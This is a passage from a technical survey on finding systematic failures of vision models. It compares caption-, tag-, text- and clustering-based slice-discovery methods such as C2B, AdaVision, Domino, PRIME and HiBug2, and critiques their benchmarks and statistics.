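*LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) presents another caption-based method, SSD-LLM, in which a language model reads image captions and summarises the subgroups in the dataset. This can reveal subgroups that nobody thought to ask about, provided the captions mention them.

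### Filtering tags and revising hypotheses

The language model can also be used after the tagging. *MAVias*, by Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, starts with an image tagger with a vocabulary of more than 4,000 tags. The tagger labels whatever it recognises in each image, and a language model then picks out the tags that have nothing to do with the correct class. For one CelebA photograph in a hair colour task, the tags included "business suit", "tie" and "stare". *MAVias* treats the irrelevant tags as possible biases and trains a new classifier to ignore them.

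This method handles bamboo because "bamboo forest" is in the tagger's vocabulary. Coverage now depends on that vocabulary and on the filter. The scratch probably has no tag, and a set of separate tags doesn't record which box is to the left of the other. The filter could also remove a useful tag, such as "beak". A language model would rightly count a beak as part of what defines a bird, but a classifier might still fail on birds whose beaks are hidden.

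A large vocabulary also makes testing harder. With 4,000 tags, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0000125 or less for each tag. Testing pairs of tags would require a much stricter threshold, because there are about eight million pairs. Adding candidates therefore makes the list more likely to include a cause, but makes a small slice less likely to pass the test.

The program built by Li and colleagues revises its hypotheses instead of working through a fixed list. It can look at the highest-scoring images, create or edit images to test an idea, and run further experiments based on the results. Once it has an explanation, it generates images with and without the supposed attribute, and starts another round if the model's scores don't separate the two groups clearly enough. In one case, its first explanation was that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The test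 images scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the program changed its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

The program can stop too soon. Li and colleagues built ten more recognisers that each depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the program identified both attributes for four of them. The other five needed only one of the two, and either would do. The program found both attributes for only one of these recognisers, probably because it stopped on the others once the first attribute explained the scores well enough.

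This matters for error discovery because a vision model often has several unrelated weaknesses. A developer could partly compensate by setting aside the images the first explanation covers and running the search again. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model's existing beliefs may limit which hypotheses it proposes and lead to confirmation bias. Further rounds help correct a poor hypothesis but don't guarantee that the program will generate the right one.

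### Checking the errors that no slice explains

Whichever method a developer uses, the errors left over give some idea of what it missed. It isn't enough to count the errors outside the reported slices, because some errors inside them would have happened anyway. Let *U* be all the images that belong to at least one reported slice. The number of errors that the slices account for is roughly

*(errors in U) − (images in U) × (error rate outside U)*.

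Suppose the reported slices for the helmet model cover 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs and contain 500 of the 1,150 errors. The other 8,000 photographs have 650 errors, a rate of 8.1%. At that rate, the 2,000 photographs would have had about 162 errors without any special weakness. The slices therefore account for about 338 errors, or 29% of the total. Counting all 500 errors would give 43%.

This calculation needs a short list of slices, because thousands of overlapping slices can cover nearly every photograph and leave too few outside them for a reliable comparison. The calculation also works best on images that the search didn't use.

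The remaining errors may have no common cause. Some may come from wrong labels or from photographs that even a person finds ambiguous. Someone has to look at these errors to find out.

The developer can draw a random sample from the 650 errors outside the slices and mix it with the same number of correctly classified photographs of the same classes. A reviewer who doesn't know which photographs were misclassified then notes anything unusual about each one. Without the correctly classified photographs, the reviewer could easily notice that many errors show a parked car and overlook that many correctly classified photographs do too.

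A pattern usually becomes noticeable only after it has appeared a few times. The table gives the chance that a sample of errors contains at least three with the same cause.

| Share of the remaining errors with that cause | 60 errors read | 200 errors read |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 58% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 12% | 76% |

If all 200 errors from the scratched camera were among the remaining 650, a sample of 60 would include about 18 of them. Reading 60 errors is therefore a quick way to catch a large omission, but it reveals little about small ones.

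The Apple team built its benchmark with a larger version of this approach. Three experienced researchers studied the combined errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, and described 42 failures. These included the cars with open doors and the surfboards on land that the team's method described poorly or missed. The researchers may also have overlooked failures, and the benchmark no longer contains the errors that could reveal them.

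Someone who notices a pattern in the images should turn it into a new attribute, tag a fresh set of images and test it like any other. Looking at the images won't reveal causes recorded only in their metadata, so the developer should also compare error rates by camera, site, date, file format and software version. In the helmet example, one camera would stand out with an error rate of 40%, even if nobody had thought of scratches.

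## Testing proposed attributes beyond the labelled test set

A developer can list the right attribute and still be unable to test it because the test set contains too few images that show it. For example, PromptAttack, a method for finding errors on rare groups of images, found that the classifier VGG16 failed systematically on "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest", according to the conference magazine *ICCV Daily 2023* (RSIP Vision, 2023). Suppose a third of minivan photographs show the rear, a quarter show a small van, one in 30 shows an orange van and one in 50 has a snowy forest behind the van. If these attributes are unrelated, only one minivan photograph in 18,000 has all four.

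A developer who downloads a classifier from a public library may have no labelled test set for its task. To test a proposed attribute, they need both images and labels from elsewhere.

### Classifier-to-Bias: from a task description to a score

Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, present a method, C2B, that starts with only a classifier and a description of its task. It has five steps:

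1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the task description and the name of one class, such as "minibus". It lists attributes that might affect the classifier, with values for each. (Guimard and colleagues call these "bias attributes" and "bias classes".)
2. The language model writes a caption for each combination of class and value, such as a minibus at night. Its instructions tell it to avoid negations.
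3. A search finds 20 images for each caption. The search uses either Bing or CLIP, which looks through CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images.
4. The caption supplies the labels, so every image found for "minibus at night" counts as a minibus and as a night scene.
5. The classifier labels the images, and C2B compares its accuracy across the values of each attribute.

The score for a value *v* is

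*φ(v) = A(v) − [sum of A(u) over the other values u] / (n − 1)*,

where *A(v)* is the classifier's accuracy on images of the class with value *v*, and *n* is the number of values the attribute has. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the classifier does worse on that value than on the others.

Suppose a helmet classifier recognises 90% of helmets in daylight, 85% at dusk and 60% at night. The score for night is 0.60 − (0.90 + 0.85) / 2 = −0.275. Dusk scores +0.10 even though the classifier does worse at dusk than in daylight, because the poor result at night lowers the average that dusk is compared with. A developer should therefore check the accuracies as well as the scores.

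C2B reported that one classifier recognised minibuses better by day than by night, and that another did better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones.

### How many known biases C2B found

Guimard and colleagues tested C2B on two datasets that already have extra labels. They used it to test FaceXFormer, which predicts facial attributes, on CelebA. They also tested four standard classifiers on ImageNet-X, which adds labels for 16 factors, such as orientation, to the ImageNet validation photographs.

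A bias counted as known if accuracy on a class differed by more than five percentage points between images with and without a labelled attribute. C2B counted as finding the bias if it proposed an attribute with a similar enough name and that attribute's score passed the same five-point threshold. The baseline was Bias-to-Text (B2T), which captions the images a classifier gets wrong and extracts common keywords. Unlike C2B, B2T needs labelled images to identify the errors.

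The table shows the results for the known biases. The C2B results use images from Bing for CelebA and from CC12M for ImageNet-X, the source that worked better on each dataset. The ImageNet-X figures are for a ResNet50 classifier.

| Known biases | CelebA: B2T | CelebA: C2B | ImageNet-X: B2T | ImageNet-X: C2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found, right direction | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Found, wrong direction | 3.1% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 11.3% |
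| Missed | 92.3% | 80.8% | 95.4% | 77.5% |

C2B found more of the known biases than B2T, despite having no labels. But on ImageNet-X, it was right only about half the time about which value of an attribute the classifier handled better. Results for the other three classifiers were similar.

Small samples probably explain much of this. If a classifier is 80% accurate on all three values of an attribute and each value has 20 images, chance alone would push a score past the five-point threshold more than half the time. The known biases are uncertain too, because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 photographs per class. If 25 of them have a given factor, the accuracy gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Many of the known biases could therefore be sampling noise, whose direction no method could predict.

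According to the supplement to *Classifier-to-Bias* (C2B), the language model never proposed 71% of the known biases on CelebA and 67% of those on ImageNet-X. For about another 10% on each dataset, it proposed a suitable attribute, but the retrieved images did not reveal the bias. A better search engine would therefore recover only a small part of the biases C2B missed.

The 29% and 33% coverage figures for the language model are among the few direct estimates for this kind of search, but they depend on how similar two names must be to count as a match. With a looser standard, the share of CelebA's known biases that C2B found, in either direction, rose from 19% to 40%, though some of the extra matches were false.

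Most of the biases C2B reported, about 68% on CelebA and 82% on ImageNet-X, did not correspond to any of the datasets' labels. The supplement presents them as evidence that C2B can discover new biases. Some may be real, but the threshold is so easy to pass by chance that it would also produce many false ones.

Guimard and colleagues checked the reported biases by having LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, tag the validation images with the proposed values. They scored each bias 1 if the two methods agreed, −1 if they found opposite biases and 0 otherwise. C2B averaged 0.22 to 0.25 on CelebA, compared with 0.10 for B2T. On ImageNet-X, it averaged 0.26 to 0.32 with Bing but only about 0.20 with CC12M, the same as B2T. LLaVA identified ImageNet-X's factors with only 39% accuracy.

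### When a retrieval error looks like a model error

C2B takes each image's label from its caption, so an image that doesn't match its caption has a wrong label. If the search for helmeted cyclists returns a bareheaded one and the classifier correctly predicts "no helmet", C2B counts that prediction as an error.

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of cyclists, with or without helmets, in any weather. A developer retrieves 20 images of helmeted cyclists in daylight and 20 in snow. The search works less well for snow because many of the cyclists it finds are wearing woollen hats. (The numbers are invented, and the error counts are averages.)

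| | Daylight | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Images that really show a helmet | 19 | 14 |
| Real errors on those images | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Images without a helmet | 1 | 6 |
| Correct answers counted as errors | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Measured error rate | 14% | 34% |

The classifier seems to do 20 points worse in snow, although snow has no effect on it. In general, if a share *t* of the retrieved images really belong to the class, the measured error rate is

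*t · e₁ + (1 − t) · (1 − e₂)*,

where *e₁* is the error rate on images that belong to the class and *e₂* is the error rate on those that don't. A perfect classifier would still have a measured error rate of *1 − t*. If *t* is the same for every value, the false errors mostly cancel out when C2B subtracts one accuracy from another. They create a bias when the search works better for some values than for others.

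An image can also show the right class but the wrong value of the attribute, such as a helmeted cyclist in rain. Like wrong tags, this usually makes a real difference look smaller.

The supplement used LLaVA to estimate how often the retrieved images matched their captions.

| Image source | Faces: right class | Faces: class and value | Objects: right class | Objects: class and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
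| Bing | 78% | 46% | 89% | 43% |
| CC12M | 68% | 42% | 78% | 38% |
| The test dataset itself | 73% | 47% | 87% | 40% |

Fewer than half of the images had both the right class and the right value. LLaVA's mistakes make these figures uncertain, but even the share with the right class is low enough to inflate the measured error rate. With CC12M, about one object image in five would count as an error even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

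Some captions guarantee a false error because they contradict the label. C2B's strongest reported biases included "lighthouse absent", "shield absent" and "toaster absent". In the first case, C2B requested images without a lighthouse but still scored the classifier against the label "lighthouse". For faces, it reported that a classifier of the attribute "young" did badly on old people. C2B acknowledges in its supplement that these are not biases and suggests adding a filter.

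Images from the web may also differ in style from those the classifier was trained on, a problem known as domain shift. The supplement reports a test of its effect, in which the same search used images from CelebA and ImageNet-X instead. On CelebA, C2B found 11.7% of the known biases in the right direction, about the same as with outside images, so domain shift wasn't the main source of error.

In another experiment, the search covered only images whose labels confirmed the right class. Agreement with LLaVA rose from 0.27 to 0.32 on CelebA and from 0.28 to 0.40 for ResNet50 on ImageNet-X. For ResNet50, the share of known biases found in the wrong direction fell from 9.6% to 4.5%, but the share found in the right direction also fell, from 8.3% to 5.2%.

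The supplement attributes the higher agreement to more accurate retrieval. For ImageNet-X, overlap between the samples could also explain it. Each class has only 50 photographs, and the search for each value needs 20, so searches for three values must share some photographs. Shared photographs make the accuracies more alike and push the scores towards zero, where they can agree with LLaVA simply because neither method finds a bias.

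### AdaVision: a person checks the images

A person can catch many retrieval errors by looking at the images before counting the vision model's mistakes. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaVision, which builds this check into the search.

The user first types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP finds matching images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, and the model under test processes them. The user marks a few results as "pass", "fail" or "off-topic". "Off-topic" covers retrieval errors and images that would be unrealistic in the model's intended use, so these don't count as model errors.

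AdaVision then searches for images similar to both the topic and the failures already found. It combines the topic's text embedding with the embeddings of up to three labelled images, giving priority to failures. Small classifiers trained on the user's labels move likely failures to the top of the results and likely off-topic images to the bottom. If the first failures are stop signs covered in snow, the next search should return more of them, and the user can narrow the topic to "stop sign in snow".

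The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics. For example, AdaVision prompts it for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. AdaVision also gives GPT-3 the topics with the most failures so far, so later suggestions depend on how the vision model being tested has performed. The user chooses which suggestions to explore.

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 an object detector and eight a captioning model. Each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes in random order, one with the full system and one with a simpler version that searched only by the topic's name.

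People found nearly twice as many failures with the full system as with the simpler version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with the full system, compared with one person using the simpler version. They also rated the task's difficulty at 3.05 out of 5 with the full system and 4.10 with the simpler one. The failures they found included a detector missing stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and a classifier associating kitchen counters with microwaves.

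The study doesn't show how much GPT-3 contributed, because the simpler version also lacked the search for similar failures and the automatic labels. In a separate experiment on 12 fixed topics, with no new ones from GPT-3, searching for similar failures found more errors, so at least part of the benefit came from the images.

A search that looks for failures also can't estimate how common they are. If a user finds ten failures among 30 images, the 33% failure rate reflects how well AdaVision finds errors. Gao and colleagues therefore took 30 topics from six ImageNet classes and retrieved new images using only each topic's name. They skipped images that didn't fit the topic or that users had already seen. The classifier failed on 28.5% of the new images, compared with 1.3% of images from generic searches such as "a photo of a banana".

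Retrieved images of a suspected weakness are better compared with the generic search results than with the original test set. The same classifier failed on 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images for these classes, partly because ImageNet applies a different standard when a picture contains several objects. CLIP may also tend to retrieve clear, typical pictures. A developer who used the test set for comparison could therefore underestimate the weakness.

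The errors AdaVision can find still depend on its image collection, LAION-5B, and its search model, CLIP. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and that CLIP's searches get worse as a topic describes more relations between objects.

### Using text as the test input

Two methods from 2023 tested classifiers with text instead of images. Zhang and colleagues developed DrML for classifiers built on CLIP's embeddings. These classifiers take an embedding as input, and CLIP can compute one from either a sentence or an image. A developer can therefore see how the classifier responds to "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" without finding such a photo.

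This works only if matching images and texts receive similar answers, although CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. Let *x* be the embedding of an image and *y* that of its caption. Zhang and colleagues assume that the difference between them is the same vector *g* for every pair, so *x = y + g*. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the image's score is then

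*w · x = w · y + w · g*.

The text receives the same score if *w · g* is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that *w · g* is zero for a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights, if *g* is at right angles to the directions in which the images vary and if the embeddings average zero in all other directions.

Suppose an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and its caption has (0.6, 0.2, −0.5), so *g* is (0, 0, 1). If the third number is 0.5 for every image, it can't help distinguish the classes, and training gives it no weight. With weights of (2, −1, 0), the image and caption both score 1.0.

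In CLIP, the assumption holds better for class averages than for individual image-text pairs. The direction of the gap for a whole class had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall direction (1 would be identical), compared with 0.70 for single pairs. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each text embedding, made the classifier's answers more consistent.

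The table compares two classifiers' accuracy on images with the accuracy DrML predicted from text. The first classifier had learned to associate birds with their usual backgrounds. The second had seen only orange triangles and green squares in training.

| Slice | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbird on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangle | 16% | 6% |
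| Orange square | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangle | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangle | 57% | over 99% |

DrML found the slices with the most errors, but it also gave two false alarms. Although the classifier got nearly all the pink triangles right, Zhang and colleagues count "pink triangle" as a correctly identified error slice because the training data contained none. They also note that texture and orientation are hard to test this way because both are hard to describe in words.

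DrML could only test classifiers built on a shared image-text space. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LaVMD, a method meant to remove this restriction. It trains a small network, the adapter, to convert CLIP's embedding of an image into the tested model's internal representation of the same image. This training requires images but no labels. Text can then pass through CLIP, the adapter and the last layer of the tested model. To supply candidate attributes, a language model, Llama2-7B, writes descriptions of imaginary images, and a program extracts keywords from them.

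LaVMD also assumes that the adapter treats text the same way it treats images. Jiang and colleagues checked this by comparing the accuracy predicted from text with the real model's accuracy on each known group. On CelebA, the average discrepancy was 3.6 points with the best settings but over 20 points with most of the others. On the NICO++ photographs, it was at least 17.6 points, which is larger than the 12-point gap between the model's accuracy on images that followed the misleading pattern (87%) and on those that didn't (75%). The best settings also varied between datasets, and a developer without labelled groups would have no way to choose them.

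LaVMD continued to work when examples of the failure were missing. On Waterbirds, Jiang and colleagues removed every validation image with an unusual background. Precision at 10 for the best-matching attributes stayed at 0.95, while Domino's fell from 1.0 to 0.75. Random choices would score 0.5.

However, only the best match counts, so a long list can score well. On NICO++, 100 common words from Wikipedia scored 0.56 and 100 from the language model scored 0.53. Keywords from captions of real images scored 0.70.

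Later methods mostly returned to testing with images. LADDER, from 2024, uses text to suggest causes but images to test them. C2B retrieves real images, while Li and colleagues' 2025 program generates new ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that text predicted a classifier's accuracy on real images better than generated images did, but they used a generator from 2022. Newer generators follow descriptions much more closely, so that result is a poor guide to choosing between text and generated images today.

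### HiBug2's predictions of unseen error slices

HiBug2 tries to predict error slices that the validation set doesn't reveal. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

In the instruction-based method, GPT receives the task, the lists of attributes and values, a few examples, and instructions like those for proposing attributes. It then names combinations that should be difficult. It receives no information about the model under test.

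Tag substitution starts from an error slice that HiBug2 has already found. It replaces one attribute value with the other value of that attribute whose CLIP text embedding is closest to the original's. For example, if "white, sitting, on grass" is an error slice, it might predict that "white, sitting, on a lawn" is also one.

Each method produced 100 slices for classifying bears, 20 for pose estimation and 40 for object detection. The table shows how far the model's average performance on the predicted slices fell below its overall performance.

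| Method | Classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based | 18.4% | 27.2% | 18.0% |
| Tag substitution | 7.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |

The instruction-based results suggest that a language model can anticipate some difficult images from the task alone. But the average drops for classification and detection are smaller than HiBug2's own 20-point margin. They are smaller still if the figures are relative, as the same paper's retraining figures are. An 18.4% relative drop from 78% accuracy would be about 14 points.

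Overall performance is also the wrong baseline for judging the predictions, because even randomly chosen slices can do worse than overall. Suppose two common slices hold 80% of the images, with 90% accuracy on each, and eight rare slices hold the rest, with 70% accuracy on each. Overall accuracy is 86%, but the average across the ten slices is 74%, so slices chosen at random would score 12 points below overall accuracy on average.

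A fair test of the instruction-based method would compare GPT's slices with random slices drawn from the same attribute lists. Each random slice would match one of GPT's in class, number of values and, roughly, number of images. A researcher would draw 1,000 such sets and record the vision model's average performance on each. If the model did as badly on only ten of them as on GPT's set, GPT's choices would contain information about where the vision model fails.

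Tag substitution needs a different comparison because each new slice keeps most of a known error slice. If a classifier fails on white, sitting teddy bears wherever they are, changing "on grass" to any other background will give another slice with many errors. The researcher should keep "white, sitting" and choose the new background at random. If the classifier fails as often on random backgrounds as on the closest one, the substitution has only found the same weakness again.

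## Comparisons with methods that cluster image embeddings

A clustering method can group images by a feature that nobody has listed, so it might find causes of error that a search that starts from hypotheses misses. In direct comparisons, methods that define slices in words have usually beaten clustering methods. But the developers of the winning method ran these comparisons, often under conditions that favoured their own method.

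### How Domino forms and names a cluster

To group the images' embeddings, Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions by the model under test. In outline, the probability that an image belongs to a cluster is proportional to

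*(size of the cluster) · (fit of the embedding) · (share with this label) · (share with this prediction)*.

Suppose two clusters of cyclists are equally large and overlap in the embedding space. In cluster A, half the cyclists are bareheaded and the model answers "helmet" half the time. In cluster B, 95% are bareheaded and the model answers "helmet" 90% of the time, so B consists mostly of mistakes. The table compares two bareheaded cyclists whose embeddings fit both clusters equally well. (The numbers are invented.)

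| Model's answer | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no helmet" (right) | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 28% |
| "helmet" (wrong) | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 77% |

These two photographs differ only in the vision model's answer, so clustering the embeddings alone would treat them identically. Eyuboglu and colleagues call their mixture model "error-aware" because it also uses the vision model's answers.

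To name a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and picks the phrase whose text embedding is closest to that average. The phrases come from a large list that people prepared in advance. Domino groups the images without using this list, so if the right phrase isn't on it, Domino can find the right images and still give them the wrong name.

### How FACTS exaggerates a bias

FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice; Yenamandra et al., 2023) looks for failures caused by misleading correlations.

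As Ghosh and colleagues describe it, the first stage trains a model with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes the model towards a simple rule, such as "water in the background means a waterbird". The model then does well on images that follow the rule and badly on those that break it, such as a waterbird in a forest. The second stage clusters the images using this model's features to find groups in which the rule doesn't hold.

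Exaggerating the bias makes the rule-breaking images easier to separate from the rest. Ghosh and colleagues object that FACTS relies on an unusual training method, so its results may not carry over to a model trained normally. A developer who has downloaded a finished model may also lack the data to train a version with exaggerated bias.

### Scoring a discovered slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino's 1,235 test cases from datasets with detailed labels. For each case, they chose a group of images and arranged the training data so that a model would fail on that group. Some groups were rare, making up 1% to 10% of their class. Others broke a correlation with a strength of 0.2 to 0.8, or had wrong labels on 1% to 30% of their images. The discovery method received the images, the correct class labels and the model's predictions, but not the labels that identified the group.

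Domino identified 36% of the hidden groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier clustering methods. It named the group exactly in 35% of the cases. The cases included ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The best clustering method of 2022 therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the planted weaknesses, so a method that needs no list can still have low coverage.

Most later papers use the same measure, precision at 10. If there are *l* known slices, and *P(i, j)* is the share of the ten highest-ranked images in discovered slice *j* that belong to known slice *i*, then

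*precision at 10 = (1 / l) · Σ (largest P(i, j) over all j)*, summed over *i* from 1 to *l*.

Taking the largest value favors methods that report more slices. Suppose a known slice contains 10% of the images. A group of ten random images would have a precision of 0.10 on average, but the best of 100 such groups would average 0.39, and the best of 3,666 would average 0.54. Real slices overlap, so they have fewer independent chances to match than random groups do, but the effect remains. Comparisons should therefore use about the same number of slices from each method.

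The measure also covers only the top ten images, so a method can score 1.0 on a known slice of 500 images by finding ten of them.

### Similar images that lie far apart

The main objection to clustering is that images with the same visible attributes can have very different embeddings. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) tested this on CelebA's portraits, using CLIP embeddings and the dataset's own attribute labels. They measured the distance between the two images in each pair that shared at least a given number of attributes. The last column shows how often such a pair was further apart than a random pair.

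| Attributes shared | Average distance | Standard deviation | Further apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 9.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 9.47 | 1.00 | 49% |
| 3 or more | 9.23 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 5 or more | 8.89 | 1.21 | 34% |
| 7 or more | 8.32 | 1.80 | 25% |

Images that share attributes are closer together, but the effect is weak. Even among pairs with seven attributes in common, one in four is further apart than two random portraits. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a cluster will inevitably include images that don't belong to the slice and will therefore be hard to describe. They report the same mismatch for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes.

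The table is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems. Two portraits that share five attributes may differ in many others, and those differences presumably affect the distance between their embeddings. The images in an error slice also need to share particular attributes, such as "male" and "visible lipstick", whereas the table counts any five. Domino also uses the labels and the model's predictions to group images, not just distance.

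In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues chose an image at random, found its nearest neighbours and counted the attributes that most of the neighbours shared. They compared that count with the largest number of attributes that the image shared with any equally large set of images from the dataset. The second count was much larger. Because they chose the second set for its shared attributes, its count was almost certain to be larger, so only the size of the difference is informative.

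### Describing the failures

Rezaei and colleagues instead propose PRIME, which starts with an image tagger that names whatever it recognises. For each class, PRIME tests combinations of up to four tags and reports a combination if accuracy drops far enough and every tag contributes to the drop. With two tags, for example, removing either one must raise accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

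On new pictures of apes, one classifier was right 69% to 73% of the time when the image had one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". Accuracy was about 55% with two of the tags and 41% with all three. A cluster might contain the same photographs of black apes hanging from branches, but it wouldn't show how much each feature mattered.

Rezaei and colleagues compared PRIME's descriptions with Domino's on several datasets. They used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the images in its group, how consistent the match was, and how well the description distinguished those images from others of the same class. PRIME did better on all three measures, even though Domino chooses phrases for their closeness to the images in CLIP's embedding space.

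That result is good evidence that PRIME's descriptions fit its groups, but it is to be expected, because PRIME forms each group from the words that later describe it. Images of apes tagged "branch" will match "branch" better than other ape images do, whether or not branches are related to the errors. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that researchers should also measure how many of a model's failures each method covers, but they focus on descriptions because coverage depends on the dataset and the method's settings.

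More obviously, Domino can give clusters names that make no sense, because it can assemble phrases from words and templates. Chen and colleagues give the examples "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal", which they credit to Gao and colleagues. Domino can choose such a phrase because its embedding happens to be close to the cluster's average. A current vision-language model could instead write a sensible caption from the images, so the nonsense is a fault of the 2022 naming step more than of clustering. A fluent caption could still be wrong, and the mistake would be harder to recognise.

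Precision at 10 and CLIP scores don't show whether a person could work out why a model fails on a group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, addresses that question with a human evaluation of slice discovery algorithms. Rezaei and colleagues cite this paper and the AdaVision paper by Gao and colleagues as evidence that good descriptions of failures are hard to produce.

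### What a cluster can reveal without a list

The example of the scratched traffic camera shows why clustering is still worth trying. CLIP's embeddings may not capture the pale arc that the model mistakes for a helmet, since captions rarely mention scratches. But the camera never moves, so all its photographs show the same street corner and probably have similar embeddings. The model also makes the same mistake on many of them, labeling a bareheaded cyclist "helmet". Both similarities would help Domino put those photographs in one cluster.

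Domino would be unlikely to name the cluster correctly. The closest phrase on its list might be "a photo of a street corner", which would point the developer towards the background. A person looking through the photographs would have a better chance, because the arc would appear in the same place in each one. Clustering has the advantage that it can group such photographs even when nobody has thought of scratches.

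Clustering depends on the photographs having something in common that the embedding represents. If 20 cameras in different places had the same scratch, their photographs would have different backgrounds, and CLIP might place them far apart in the embedding space. A list of attributes that happened to include "pale arc above the head" would then work better than clustering, provided the tagger could detect the arc.

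### HiBug against Domino

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug's checks for correlations and rare cases on problems from Domino's benchmark, which let them compare the two methods. They used published averages for Domino. For correlations, its mean precision at 10 was 50%, and it gave the correct description 41% of the time. They suggest multiplying the two to get the probability that Domino gives the user correct feedback, which comes to 20.5%. For rare cases, the averages are 60% and 39%, which gives 23.4%.

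Multiplying Domino's mean precision by its description rate is unsound. A mean precision of 50% means that half of the top ten images were right on average, not that Domino found the slice in half of the problems. Multiplying also assumes that finding a slice and naming it are unrelated, although a cluster full of the right images should be easier to name. If the description rate covers all the problems, as Domino's overall rate of 35% does, it already includes the cases where bad clustering led to a bad name, so multiplying by the precision counts those failures twice. The description rate alone is a better match for what Chen and colleagues measured in HiBug.

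HiBug was also tested on a selected subset of the benchmark's problems. Of the 880 correlation problems, Chen and colleagues kept the 457 with a correlation above 0.7. They left out 19 of the 118 rare-case problems because the supposed rare case wasn't a kind of the labelled object, as with "menu" for "food". The last column of the table counts every excluded problem as a failure for HiBug, which gives a lower limit on its success rate.

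| | HiBug, selected problems | Domino, product | Domino, description rate | HiBug, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 72.6% of 457 | 20.5% | 41% | at least 38% of 880 |
| Rare cases | 66.6% of 99 | 23.4% | 39% | at least 56% of 118 |

HiBug stays ahead on rare cases even by this harsh count, but its lead on correlations could disappear. HiBug can also report several correlated values for one model, which gives it more than one chance to include the right answer.

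The hidden groups suit a hypothesis-first method. Eyuboglu and colleagues took them from existing class names and labelled attributes, such as "male" in CelebA, to be sure that each group had a clear meaning. But "gender" is one of the first attributes a language model lists for photographs of people, so finding it is little evidence about causes that the model would not propose.

### The GESD benchmark for object detection

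GESD, the Apple team's benchmark from *GH-ESD*, contains failures described by experts. The table shows the results for its 21 detection failures. An asterisk marks methods the team adapted for the purpose. HiBug2 appears twice because the team ran it with both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | FACTS* | HiBug* | HiBug2, GPT | HiBug2, Gemini | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
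| Precision at 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision at 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

FACTS, the only clustering method in the table, had the lowest precision at 10 and 20 and barely beat HiBug at 5. But it was made for classifiers that give one answer per image, so to use it on detectors, the team marked a whole image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. If a detector errs on 10% of objects and an image contains ten objects, this rule would mark about 65% of images as errors. FACTS would then have to find a pattern in images that mostly differ from the rest by one object. GESD also combines the mistakes of several detectors, so there is no single model whose bias FACTS could exaggerate.

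A fairer test would have clustered the objects themselves. The team mentions VISLIX, a 2025 system that does this and uses a language model to summarise the clusters, but leaves it out of the table. The scores therefore show only that clustering whole images works badly for finding object-level failures.

The results for GH-ESD and HiBug2 are closer. The methods are almost level on the top five images, and GH-ESD's advantage appears further down the ranking. The measure may explain part of this advantage, because GH-ESD gives each object a graded score, so its slices have a natural order, whereas a tag either applies or doesn't. But GH-ESD's lead is more impressive given that it had only 102 slices, while HiBug2 had 3,666 and so more chances of a lucky match.

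The lead is also uncertain because the benchmark has few failures. GH-ESD's scores on the 21 failures range from 0.2 to 1.0, and their average has a standard error of about 0.05. If HiBug2's scores vary as much and are independent of GH-ESD's, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could explain it. Both methods probably score low on some of the same failures, which would make the difference more reliable, but the team doesn't publish HiBug2's score for each failure.

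The team's comparison of how well the slices matched the experts' descriptions has the same limitation. GH-ESD's coverage of 90% and HiBug2's of 71% amount to about 19 and 15 of the 21 failures, a difference of four. The gap in the share of slices that matched is larger, but the instructions to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, required a match to have the same object, context, condition and action. These are easier to state in a full sentence than in two or three tags. The team didn't report this comparison for FACTS.

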